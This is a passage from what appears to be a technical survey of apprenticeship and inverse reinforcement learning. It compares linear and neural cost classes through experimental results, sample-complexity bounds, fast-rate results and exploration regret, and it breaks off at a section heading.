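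When the best combination still misses the true cost by ε, the two bounds can be combined:

true gap ≤ (|a₁| + … + |a_n|) · G + 2εH

A closer fit may need larger coefficients, so the combination with the smallest ε doesn't always give the smallest bound.

Xu and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the class can't be too simple. If the class contains only constant functions, every learner has a gap of zero, however badly it performs. A richer class lowers the coefficient but makes the expert's expected costs harder to estimate from a limited number of demonstrations.

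### Does the true cost have to be in the class at all?

Ho and Ermon object to linear classes because these classes often contain no cost that explains the expert's behavior. In their account, an apprenticeship learner in effect encodes the expert as a cost from the class, then decodes that cost into a policy by planning. If the class has no suitable cost, the encoding loses information that planning can't restore.

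Shani and colleagues reply that a linear function may produce an optimal policy even when it can't represent the true cost. They support this with experiments but don't say when it holds.

By the bound above, replacing the true cost with one that differs by at most ε per state changes any policy's total cost by at most εH. The best policy is therefore guaranteed to stay the best if it beats every other deterministic policy by more than 2εH. Long tasks rarely satisfy this condition, because some other policy is usually only slightly worse than the best one.

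But a cost can be wrong by much more and still have the same best policy. Suppose an agent starts in cell 9 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9 and has 20 steps. The true cost is 0 in cell 0 and 1 everywhere else. The only features are the distance x/9 from cell 0 and a constant. The best linear fit is 4/9 + x/9, with a largest error of 4/9. The penalty term 2εH is then about 17.8, but even the worst policy, which never reaches cell 0, has a total cost only 11 higher than the best one, so the bound is useless here. Walking straight to cell 0 is still the best policy under both costs.

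An apprentice needs the class to contain a cost c under which the expert's occupancy measure is the only optimal one. A cost with the same best policy as the true cost isn't quite enough, because the apprentice looks for a policy whose gap is small over the whole class instead of planning for one fitted cost. If its worst-case gap is zero or less, its expected cost under c is no higher than the expert's. Only the expert's occupancy measure achieves that, so the apprentice's must be identical, and the two perform equally well under the true cost, whatever it is. In the corridor, an expert that walks straight to cell 0 has the lowest possible total distance, and an apprentice can match that total only by doing the same.

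Whether this condition holds depends on the expert as well as the features. Suppose the true cost is again 1 in rooms B and C and 0 elsewhere, but the expert always enters room A. The linear cost −(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 is −1 in room A, −1/2 in rooms B and C, and 0 in rooms D and E, so room A is the only optimal choice. A learner that matches the expert's features therefore always enters room A and has a true gap of zero, even though ε is still 1/2. An imperfect match is also safe here, because every other room has a linear cost at least 1/2 higher than room A's, so a learner with a gap of 0.05 enters other rooms in at most 10% of episodes.

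When the expert alternates between rooms A and D, as in the original example, a linear cost that makes both rooms optimal must give them the same cost, so the two weights must add up to zero. Rooms B and C then have opposite costs, and one of them has a lower cost than A and D unless both weights are zero. The only linear cost that explains this expert therefore makes every policy equally good, which is why the B–C learner can have a gap of zero.

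If an expert that mixes two different behaviours is optimal for some cost, each behaviour is also optimal by itself, so no cost makes the mixed expert the only optimal one. Shani and colleagues' reply is therefore most convincing for experts that act deterministically. Ho and Ermon are right that the usual guarantee fails when the true cost is outside the class, but the learner can still succeed.

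### Experiments in which linear costs fell behind

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two linear methods on eight simulated control tasks. The linear methods were feature expectation matching (FEM), which limits the cost weights to the ℓ2 ball, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), which limits them to the simplex. Both used the policy-gradient algorithm of Ho and colleagues, which recalculates the worst weights in every round. All three methods trained the same policy network with the same amount of experience. The experts were policies trained on the true cost, and each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs.

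These are the average scores with the largest number of demonstrations tested, where higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 10 | 19 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −200 | −77 | −94 | −79 | −75 |
| Mountain Car | 10 | −200 | −100 | −120 | −101 | −99 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
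| Walker | 25 | 1 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |

FEM scored about the same as GAIL on the three simplest tasks, and both linear methods came close to GAIL on Hopper. On the other four tasks, both were far behind it. Even behaviour cloning beat them on HalfCheetah, with a score of 3,719, and on Ant, with 3,236.

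On Ant, FEM scored −2,053 with four demonstrations and did worse with 25, so a shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the result. The cause may be the penalty on squared motor commands in the task's standard reward. If the features include the commands but not their squares, a learner can jerk its motors back and forth, match the expert's average commands and still incur a large penalty. Ho and Ermon don't list the features they used, so this is a guess.

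A low score can also come from poor training. The class is the problem if a learner matches the expert's features closely and still scores badly, while the optimiser is the problem if the learner never gets close to matching them. The published scores don't show which of these happened.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three demonstrations of 1,000 steps, three random seeds and three million steps of experience. They also included adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and a Wasserstein version of GAIL, which trains a network directly on the gap between learner and expert, with a penalty on its slope. The scores are discounted totals with γ = 0.999:

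| Task | FEM | GTAL | Wasserstein GAIL | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1,150 | −1,509 | 2,670 | 3,303 | 3,339 | 4,097 |
| Hopper | 1,878 | 1,732 | 1,184 | 2,188 | 2,178 | 2,223 |
| Walker2d | 1,040 | 1,766 | 1,565 | 1,878 | 2,912 | 3,152 |

GAIL beat both linear methods on every task, but Wasserstein GAIL did so only on HalfCheetah. Wasserstein GAIL came last on Hopper and behind GTAL on Walker2d, although its results varied a lot between runs. A neural cost was therefore not enough on its own to beat a linear one.

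In the same experiment, FEM and GTAL scored higher than the expert on Hopper and Walker2d at γ = 0.9, where the effective horizon is about ten steps. On Walker2d, FEM's total was 37% of the expert's at γ = 0.99 and 33% at γ = 0.999. A fixed error per step would produce a roughly constant percentage loss like this over long horizons, but a policy that walks badly could too.

### Experiments in which linear costs kept up

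Linear costs work well when the features suit the task. Ho and colleagues tested FEM in a two-dimensional world with moving targets, some to catch and some to avoid. The true cost was a weighted sum of the features they gave the learner, which measured effort and contact with targets. With their more stable policy optimiser, the learner imitated the expert almost perfectly whether its policy received 27, 52 or 102 sensor readings, so a large number of readings does not by itself prevent linear costs from working. In a navigation task with smoothly varying costs, the learner matched the expert's performance using features from an earlier method.

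In 2021, Shani and colleagues compared linear OAL, neural OAL and GAIL on control tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Ho and Ermon also used for their harder tasks. Each method received 10 expert trajectories, and the published learning curves are averages over five random seeds. They ran every method with both TRPO, a policy optimiser that learns only from fresh trajectories, and mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), which reuses stored experience.

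Linear OAL did almost as well as neural OAL, and both did better than GAIL with either optimiser. In their introduction, Shani and colleagues more cautiously call OAL comparable to GAIL. MDPO did much better than TRPO for all three methods, so the choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice between linear and neural costs. Shani and colleagues point out that linear costs are also easier to interpret and faster to compute, and that they need no network design.

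The comparison was not entirely even. With TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the two neural methods started from a policy pretrained by behaviour cloning, while linear OAL started from scratch and was still competitive. GAIL, however, ran without the slope penalty that had steadied it in the separate HalfCheetah test. Shani and colleagues also say that GAIL may have done poorly on Humanoid because it had less experience and expert data than Ho and Ermon had needed there.

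Shani and colleagues don't list the features that linear OAL used, and the meaning of the result depends on those features. A weighted sum of raw sensor readings would be a much smaller class than a weighted sum of readings, their squares and their products.

Chen and colleagues tested a "kernel" reward, a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. Its frozen layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, compute 512 random nonlinear features, and the reward is linear in those features. With 500 expert trajectories per task and five runs each, it performed only slightly worse than the fully trained network on Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper. Making ten reward updates per round instead of one made little difference to its performance.

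Chen and colleagues chose the step sizes that gave the highest average true reward. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do the same. Because the test used 500 trajectories, it also can't show how well either class performs when demonstrations are scarce.

### How far the cost class explains the results

None of these experiments changed the cost class and nothing else:

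| Comparison | Linear or kernel result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon: FEM and GTAL against GAIL | Far behind on four of eight tasks | GAIL trains a classifier and updates it gradually, while the linear methods recalculate the worst cost each round |
| Xu and colleagues: FEM and GTAL against Wasserstein GAIL | Worse on one task, better on one, mixed on one | Slope penalty, gradual cost updates |
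| Shani and colleagues: linear against neural OAL | Almost level | Penalties on the network's output and slope, pretraining for the neural version on two tasks |
| Chen and colleagues: kernel against neural reward | Slightly behind | Weight normalisation for the neural version |

Linear costs did much worse, and consistently so, only in comparisons with GAIL, which also changes the training objective. When the linear and neural versions shared an objective and a similar update rule, as in the last two rows, the difference was small. Part of GAIL's advantage over FEM and GTAL therefore probably comes from how it trains its cost function.

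The way the cost changes between rounds may be part of the reason. FEM jumps to the worst weights for the latest batch of trajectories, and when the learner is close to the expert, sampling noise can turn those weights in almost any direction. Linear OAL moves its weights in small steps, so the policy is trained on a more stable cost. FEM did badly on HalfCheetah in two studies, while linear OAL was competitive there. This suggests that the update rule contributes to the difference, unless the two methods used very different features.

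These tasks are also a weak test of what happens when the true cost is outside the class. In the running tasks, the standard reward is mostly forward speed, with a penalty on squared motor commands and, in some tasks, a bonus for staying upright. If forward speed is one of the features, a linear cost can come close to the true one. Shani and colleagues' result is then good evidence that linear costs suffice for tasks like these, but weaker evidence that they suffice for tasks such as driving, where the cost of speed depends on how near the next car is.

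## How many demonstrations does each class need?

The learner has to estimate the expert's expected cost under every cost function in the class from the same N demonstrations. A policy that matches the demonstrations is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also matches the expert who produced them.

Chen and colleagues define it by comparing two worst-case gaps. Let Ĝ(π) be a policy's gap against the demonstrations and G(π) its gap against the expert. A learned policy π̂ generalises with error ε if, with high probability,

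|Ĝ(π̂) − G(π̂)| ≤ ε

Suppose the expert in the five rooms enters rooms A and D equally often, but seven of its ten demonstrations end in room A. A learner that copies the frequencies in the demonstrations has a tabular gap of 0 against the demonstrations and 0.2 against the expert. In general, the two gaps differ by at most Δ, the largest sampling error over the class, so each class needs enough demonstrations to make Δ small.

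### From one cost to a whole class

Take a task with one step, so that each demonstration contributes one cost between 0 and 1. For a cost that someone fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average over N demonstrations misses the expected cost by more than ε:

P(miss by more than ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, 185 demonstrations suffice.

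That is not enough for the learner, because the worst-case cost depends on the data. If the expert happened to enter some cells too often in the sample, a rich class contains a cost that singles out exactly those cells. The average therefore has to be accurate for all costs in the class at once.

The union bound handles this. The chance that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so with M costs the failure probability is at most 2M·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

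N ≥ log(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of cost functions in the class. At ε = 0.1, doubling the class adds about 35 demonstrations, whatever the class's original size. Halving ε adds more, because it quadruples the total.

### A grid of 16,384 cells

In a one-step version of Abbeel and Ng's 16,384-cell test grid, the expert enters one cell per episode and the cost depends only on that cell. We again allow an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05.

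The tabular class contains infinitely many tables, but the union bound needs only some of them. The sampling error is a weighted sum of the table's entries, so it is largest at a corner of the cube, where every entry is 0 or 1. There are 2^16,384 corners. The formula gives

N ≥ (16,384 × log 2 + log 40) / 0.02 ≈ 568,000

For the linear class, take 64 features between 0 and 1 and weights in the ℓ1 ball. Only the feature with the largest error then matters, so it is enough to estimate 64 averages:

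N ≥ log(2 × 64 / 0.05) / 0.02 ≈ 393

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any pattern of visits, and many patterns need fewer demonstrations. If the expert always enters the same cell, one demonstration is enough to determine its whole occupancy measure. If the expert spreads its visits evenly over all the cells, the average tabular error falls to 0.1 at about 261,000 demonstrations, so the bound is roughly twice as high as it needs to be. The bound is looser for the linear class. If the 64 features record which of 64 regions the agent is in, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid, and the expert visits the regions equally often, each feature averages only 1/64, and a direct calculation shows that 40 demonstrations are enough.

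The two counts also bound only Δ, and the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to 2Δ. Keeping that excess below 0.1 requires Δ = 0.05 and four times as many demonstrations, or about 2.3 million for tabular costs and 1,570 for linear ones.

### Covering numbers

A neural-network class has no convenient list of corners, so the covering number M(η) replaces the number of costs. M(η) is the size of the smallest cover, a set chosen so that every function in the class is within η of some member at every state and action. For example, the five constant costs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constant costs between 0 and 1 to within 0.1.

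The union bound applies to the cover. Moving from any cost to its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the sample average by at most η and the true expectation by at most η. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

Δ ≤ 2η + √( log(2M(η)/δ) / (2N) )

A finer cover reduces the first term but raises the second.

For a table with S entries, each entry needs about 1/(2η) values, so M(η) = (1/(2η))^S. With η = 0.005, the grid has 100^16,384 functions, and the bound on Δ falls to 0.1 at about 4.7 million demonstrations. This is eight times the number from the corners, but the grid method works for almost any class.

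The logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of free parameters multiplied by a factor logarithmic in the precision. A tabular class has S·A free parameters if the cost doesn't depend on the step, and a linear class has k. For a neural network of fixed size with bounded weights, the count is roughly the number of weights.

The class is much larger if the costs must be Lipschitz but the network's size is not limited. A Lipschitz function of p inputs can rise or fall almost independently in each small cell of the input space, so log M(η) grows like (1/η)^p. With HalfCheetah's 17 sensor readings as inputs, halving the error can take about 2^17 (131,000) times as many demonstrations in the worst case. A designer who wants the smooth training signal of the Wasserstein distance therefore still has to limit the network's size.

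### Demonstrations with many steps

The calculations so far treat each demonstration as one observation. A demonstration of H steps contains more information than one observation but less than H independent ones, because each state depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming that the expert's trajectories mix, meaning that the dependence between what happens now and what happens j steps later fades as j grows. They assume it falls at least as fast as β₀·exp(−β₁·j^α), for some positive constants β₀, β₁ and α. They also assume that the expert's visits follow the same distribution at every step.

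The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks, long enough that blocks with a gap between them are almost independent. It then analyses the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. The block length is of order

ζ = [ log(β₀·H/δ) / β₁ ]^(1/α)

and the data count as about n = N·H/ζ independent observations. Suppose the dependence shrinks by a factor of e every five steps (β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0.2, α = 1), and there are 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.05, ζ is about 50, so the 10,000 recorded steps are worth about 200 independent ones.

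The theorem concerns rewards no larger than B and measures the gap per step. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the learned policy's gap exceeds the smallest gap that any candidate policy achieves by at most

B · √( [ log M(1/√n) + log(1/δ) ] / n )

plus the error left over from imperfect training. The bound has the same form as the one for a single step, with n in place of N.

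Chen and colleagues work out the order of log M for two classes of reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. For weighted sums of k fixed features, it is k. The features can be nonlinear functions of the state, as long as they are Lipschitz. For ReLU networks whose layers never increase the norm of their input, it is width² × depth.

If we take the width as 1,024 and the depth as 3, the complexity term for the fully trained network in the experiments is about 6,000 times that for the kernel reward's 512 features, so the bound would require about 6,000 times as many observations for the same error. Yet the two rewards performed almost equally well with the same 500 trajectories, which may have been ample for both.

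They remark that the designer must therefore trade generalisation against representation, the class's ability to tell policies apart. The theorem isn't enough to find the best compromise because it omits the representation error, which adds separately to the true gap.

The mixing assumption also excludes some ordinary tasks. For example, a driver might choose a lane at the start of each trip and stay in it. A longer recording of one trip then gives no new information about how often the driver chooses each lane, so estimating this requires recording more trips.

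### k log k or log k trajectories?

Abbeel and Ng avoid the mixing assumption by treating each whole trajectory as one observation. Their theorem requires

N ≥ (2kH²/ε²) · log(2k/δ)

trajectories to come within ε of the expert's expected total, with H again standing in for 1/(1 − γ). Syed and Schapire's bound for MWAL is

N ≥ (2H²/ε′²) · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε, and smaller if planning or the features introduce other errors. With 64 features, an error of 0.1 per step and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 100,000 trajectories and the second about 14,000. The first grows in proportion to k log k and the second to log k, so the difference widens as the designer adds features.

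The extra k again comes from Euclidean distance. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the error in each feature separately. If every feature could be off by x, the whole vector could be off by √k·x, so Abbeel and Ng require each feature to be within ε/(2√k). The number of trajectories grows with the inverse square of that allowed error, so the √k becomes a factor of k.

However, their true weights lie in the ℓ1 ball, so only the largest error in any one feature matters. Write Φ̂^E for the feature totals estimated from the demonstrations. The learner's error under the true weights w* splits into two parts:

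|w* · (Φ(π̂) − Φ^E)| ≤ |w* · (Φ(π̂) − Φ̂^E)| + |w* · (Φ̂^E − Φ^E)|

The algorithm makes the first part at most ε/2, and the second is at most ε/2 if each feature's estimated total is within ε/2 of its true value. Estimating the totals this accurately takes (2H²/ε²)·log(2k/δ) trajectories, where k appears only inside the logarithm. The argument works when some policy can achieve the estimated totals exactly, which is the case Abbeel and Ng prove in full.

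Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also covers the projection algorithm, so they don't claim an improvement here. Xu and colleagues list k log k and log k as the requirements of the two algorithms, which makes the difference look more fundamental than it probably is.

Both bounds are far above the few trajectories that Abbeel and Ng's learner needed in their grid.

### Norm limits and parameter counts

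The ℓ1 ball has a striking effect on the one-step grid. Suppose the designer uses one indicator feature per cell, so that the linear class has 16,384 weights, exactly as many as the table has entries. The counts for an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05 are:

| Cost class | Adjustable numbers | Sufficient demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 features, ℓ1 ball | 64 | 393 |
| 16,384 cell indicators, ℓ1 ball | 16,384 | 670 |
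| 1,000,000 features, ℓ1 ball | 1,000,000 | 876 |
| Bounded tabular costs | 16,384 | About 568,000 |

The second and fourth classes have the same number of parameters, but the table needs about 850 times as many demonstrations as the ℓ1 ball. A table can assign a cost of 1 to every cell that the sample happens to overrepresent, so thousands of tiny errors add up. In the ℓ1 ball, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the errors average out. However, this limit also prevents the class from assigning a cost of 1 to half the cells at once.

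Something similar holds for networks. Xu and colleagues give a bound in which the complexity of the class is of order

depth^(3/2) · s^(depth − 1) · b

Here s limits each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input vector, and b limits the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors across a layer's units. The complexity doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. In a network with four layers, doubling s multiplies the complexity by 8 without adding any weights. Width matters indirectly, since each unit with substantial weights adds to b, but a thousand extra units with weights near zero would hardly change it.

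Chen and colleagues' network bound also limits the spectral norms, but it contains width² × depth, so it loosens with every added unit, even one that barely affects the output. Which bound is tighter depends on the network.

The formula suggests that using fewer layers or keeping the network's slope small would improve generalisation. Xu and colleagues found that removing layers made no significant difference to GAIL, but penalising the slope did. On three control tasks, penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 worked better than no penalty or a coefficient of 10. This fits the trade-off, since a strong penalty leaves too few cost functions to distinguish the learner from the expert. But the penalty also makes adversarial training more stable, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better generalisation.

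Xu and colleagues count state–action pairs instead of trajectories, and they suggest this explains why GAIL performs well with incomplete trajectories. Their analysis treats the pairs as independent, so it is most convincing when the pairs come from many different trajectories.

### When the error falls as 1/N

All the bounds above fall as 1/√N, so a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. These bounds can be pessimistic. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved a rate of 1/N for tabular problems, so a tenfold smaller error takes only ten times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved the same rate for clones of deterministic experts in 2024. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour followed with a result for linear rewards in May 2026, and Zhou and colleagues with one for convex reward classes in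 September 2026.

The four results measure different errors:

| Result | Main assumption | Error that falls as 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite numbers of states and actions | Shortfall in true reward, averaged over all possible sets of demonstrations |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert that belongs to the policy class | Shortfall in true reward, with high probability |
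| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Linear rewards and a fixed bonus for randomness | Divergence between trajectory distributions, and squared error in the weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | Convex reward class, with penalties on both reward and policy | Gap in the penalised objective |

### The tabular result

A tabular clone of a deterministic expert can go wrong only in states that the demonstrations miss. Suppose the expert visits a state with probability p. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the state adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected chance of meeting an unseen state. This product is at most about 0.37/N for any p, so the total over S states is at most about 0.37·S/N.

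If each episode starts in one of 16,384 cells and involves one decision, the clone's expected error falls below 0.1 after about 60,000 demonstrations and below 0.01 after about 600,000. Over H steps, errors compound, and Rajaraman and colleagues give a bound of order S·H²/N for S states and N demonstrations. They prove that no learner can do better in the worst case without knowing the transition probabilities, even if it can ask the expert what to do during training.

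The rate barely changes when the expert acts at random. The clone copies the observed frequencies, and the bound grows only by a factor of log N. With a random expert, the choice of error measure matters a great deal. Suppose an expert enters rooms A and D with probability 1/2 each and gives 100 demonstrations. The observed frequency of room A has a standard deviation of 0.05. If only room A is costly, the clone does better than the expert on some sets of demonstrations and worse on others, and these differences average out to an expected shortfall of zero. A typical clone still has a worst-case gap of about 0.04.

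A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better over long episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. It then uses the second half to match the expert's visits, but only along trajectories that have passed through a state missing from the first half.

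The probability of such trajectories is about S·H/N. Estimating S frequencies that add up to m gives a total error of order √(S·m/N). Ordinary matching has m = 1, which gives √(S/N) per step. Here m = S·H/N, so the error falls to S·√H/N per step, or S·H^(3/2)/N over the episode. This bound holds for deterministic experts.

Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary matching can't achieve this rate, because it can choose a wrong action where the demonstrations show the right one, as in the earlier example with two starting states. This criticism applies directly to learners that use bounded tabular costs, whose objective doesn't use all the information in the demonstrations.

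### Deterministic experts

Foster and colleagues' bound measures the quantity that apprenticeship learning cares about: how far the learned policy falls short of the expert under the true reward. For a clone fitted by maximum likelihood within a policy class Π, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8H · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities that the expert and the clone assign to each whole trajectory. Maximum likelihood makes this distance of order 1/N. What that means for behaviour depends on the expert:

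- If a deterministic expert always enters room A and the clone strays with a small probability q, the squared distance is about q. The chance of straying is then of order 1/N.
- If the expert enters rooms A and D with probability 1/2 each and the clone uses 1/2 + x and 1/2 − x, the squared distance is about x². The error x is then of order 1/√N.

For experts that act at random, Foster and colleagues therefore obtain a term of order 1/√N and prove that it is unavoidable in the worst case. The term is proportional to σ, which measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward, so it matters for experts that sometimes choose worse actions at random. An expert that is optimal under the true cost randomizes only among equally good actions, so σ is zero and the shortfall again falls as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor.

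This bound doesn't depend on a cost class, because if the clone's trajectories are close to the expert's, its cost is also close to the expert's under every bounded table. The bound's assumption is about Π, whose size can matter as much as the size of a cost class.

On the grid with four actions and 100 steps, log|Π| is 16,384 × log 4 if the expert follows the same rule at every step. With a permitted shortfall of 0.1 per step, about 1.8 million demonstrations then suffice for cloning, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give about 9.1 million for matching with tabular costs. For a shortfall of 0.01, the numbers are 18 million and 909 million. If the expert's rule can differ at every step, log|Π| is 100 times as large, and the bound for cloning at 0.1 rises to about 180 million. Cloning's faster rate then gives it a smaller bound than matching only when the permitted shortfall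 is very small.

No method can improve on 1/N in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner's expected shortfall is at least of order H/N.

### Fast rates from regularisation

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study linear rewards with a fixed bonus for randomness in the policy. They measure error in two ways. The first is the amount by which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the learner's exceeds the smallest divergence the class allows. The second is the squared error in the weights, with directions that affect behaviour more counting for more.

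The bonus makes the training loss curved, and this curvature explains the rate. With one feature, let h be the curvature at the best weight and e the sampling error in the expert's feature total. The error moves the minimum by about e/h and raises the true loss by about e²/(2h). Since e is of order 1/√N for N demonstrations, this increase is of order 1/N.

The policy itself improves more slowly. Suppose the expert enters rooms A and D with equal probability, and a learner with 100 demonstrations enters room A with probability 0.55, which gives a divergence of 0.005. With 10,000 demonstrations, the learner might enter room A with probability 0.505, which gives a divergence of 0.00005. The divergence falls by a factor of 100, but the learner's error under a cost on room A falls only by a factor of 10, from 0.05 to 0.005. The new rate for the divergence is therefore consistent with the older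 1/√N rate for the error in this example.

The theorem also requires that every change in the weights changes the behaviour, and that N exceeds a threshold, which rises as the curvature weakens. For deterministic environments with realisable rewards and a fixed bonus, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound of order k/N for the squared weight error, so the weights can't converge faster than 1/√N.

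Zhou and colleagues get their curvature from a penalty on squared rewards, averaged over the expert's and the learner's visits. Suppose both visit an entry with probability m, but sampling produces a spurious difference of δ between their visit frequencies. The reward r that best exploits this difference maximises δ·r − ½·α·m·r², where α is the strength of the penalty. The maximum, δ²/(2αm), is the spurious gain, and it is of order 1/(αN) because δ is of order √(m/N). Without the penalty, the reward would grow to its limit and the gain would be of order √(m/N).

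Reaching a gap of ε in the penalised objective takes on the order of H·log M/(αε) expert trajectories, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where M is the covering number of the reward class. A richer class has a larger M, so it needs more demonstrations. A second error term, of order 1/K, depends on the number of episodes K that the learner runs.

They caution that the result doesn't imply the same rate for the ordinary gap. With rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty can hide a true gap of up to αH/2. If we ignore the policy penalty, we must reduce α to about ε/H to get an ordinary gap of about ε. Substituting this into the requirement gives H²·log M/ε², which is the 1/√N rate again.

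## How much exploration does each class need when the environment is unknown?

The classical bounds for linear costs depend on the number of features k but not on the number of states S. In an appendix, Shani and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions that the cost is a weighted sum of k features and that the learner either knows the transition probabilities or has a perfect simulator. MWAL's bound of order log k, for example, is on the number of planning problems solved on a computer, not the number of episodes in the real environment. A learner that has to estimate the transitions must explore, and the bounds then depend on S again unless the transitions also have some structure.

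Suppose the five rooms lie behind unmarked doors, and the learner has a video that shows which rooms the expert entered but not which doors it used. The learner knows it must match two averages, (½, ½), but not where any door leads. If there are 1,000 doors and only one leads to a room with either feature on, the learner needs about 500 attempts on average to find that room, even though the cost has only two unknown weights.

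### Apprenticeship regret

Shani and colleagues measure the price of learning with the apprenticeship regret. This is the learner's total excess cost over K episodes, under the worst cost in the class:

Reg(K) = max_{c ∈ C} Σ_{i=1}^{K} [ ⟨c, d^{π^i}⟩ − ⟨c, d^E⟩ ]

Here π^i is the policy in episode i. A poor policy counts equally in early and late episodes, which suits a car that learns on real roads. The same cost applies to all K episodes, so opposite errors can cancel, as they do when a learner cycles between rooms A and D.

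Dividing the regret by K gives the worst-case gap of the average policy. For OAL, Shani and colleagues prove that with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N)

An average gap of order ε therefore takes about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes and H³SA/ε² demonstrations.

The second term comes from the demonstrations and grows in proportion to K because the learner imitates the same imperfect sample in every episode. The two terms are equal when K = HSN, which is 640 episodes for ten demonstrations of a task with 32 steps and two states. After that, the error from the demonstrations is the larger part of the bound.

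The policy updates and the cost updates each contribute √(H⁴S²AK) to the first term. Most of this comes from not knowing the transitions. With exact transitions, the standard analysis of mirror descent gives a policy regret of order H²√(K log A), which doesn't depend on S. The cost regret falls to order H√(SAK). It is larger in OAL because the algorithm computes its own occupancy measure from an estimated model. A learner that knew the transitions could also run all K rounds on a computer without acting in the environment.

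Guarding against every bounded cost doesn't make exploration less efficient, a result Shani and colleagues find perhaps surprising. The regret grows with √K, as it does for the best algorithms that know the cost.

### How the bonuses work

The bonus that OAL subtracts from the cost makes rarely tried actions look cheap. Its size is:

b_h(s, a) = H · √( 4S · log(3H²SAK/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of times the learner has already taken action a in state s at step h (or 1 if it never has), and δ is a small failure probability. The square root is an upper limit on the total error in the estimated next-state probabilities. This error can change the expected future cost by at most H times its size, so subtracting the bonus makes the cost estimate optimistic. If the action turns out to have a low cost, the learner has found a good action; otherwise, the attempt improves the model and shrinks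 the bonus.

Adding up the bonuses also explains the S² in the bound. An entry that the learner tries n times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is about 2√n. There are HSA entries and HK tries in total, and the sum is largest when the tries are spread evenly:

HSA · 2√(K/(SA)) = 2H√(SAK)

Multiplying by the factor H√S in the bonus gives order H²S√(AK), which equals √(H⁴S²AK). This grows in proportion to S because adding states gives the learner both more states to visit and more probabilities to estimate for each action.

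### Does a learner with an expert need to explore?

Shani and colleagues tested whether deliberate exploration is wasteful when an apprentice already has an expert to follow. They used a chain of 32 steps with two states, s⁰ and s¹. In s⁰, action a⁰ keeps the agent there with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves it to s¹, while a¹ always leads to s¹. An agent in s¹ can never return to s⁰. The expert always chooses a⁰.

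This chain is hard for ordinary reinforcement learning if the only large reward is in s⁰ at the last step and there are small rewards in s¹ along the way. It should be easier for an apprentice, because the demonstrations provide information at every step they cover. Shani and colleagues ran OAL for 10,000 episodes with and without bonuses, varied the number of demonstrations, and averaged the results over 400 random seeds. The bonuses lowered the regret for every number of demonstrations.

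Without bonuses, the learner can fail through bad luck. If its only attempt at a⁰ at some step happens to end in s¹, its model predicts that a⁰ always leads there. The two actions then seem to have the same consequences, and the learner has less reason to try a⁰ again. A bonus keeps a⁰ attractive until the learner has more evidence.

Fitting the initial transition model to the expert's trajectories helped almost as much as the bonuses when α was small, and using both was better still. Fitting the model helped little when α was large, because even the expert rarely stayed in s⁰ for long. With α = 0.1, for instance, the expert is still in s⁰ at the last step in only 4% of episodes, so ten demonstrations will probably include no such episode.

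The regret fell towards a fixed level as the number of demonstrations, N, increased. Shani and colleagues link this level to the second term of their bound, but that term vanishes as N grows, so the first term seems a better explanation.

The experiment shows that bonuses can help an apprentice, but it used a single small environment of a kind designed to make exploration hard. It is also a poor test of the bound's size, because the first term, without constants and logarithms, is about 290,000 for this chain, close to the largest possible regret of 32 × 10,000 = 320,000.

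### When demonstrations can replace exploration

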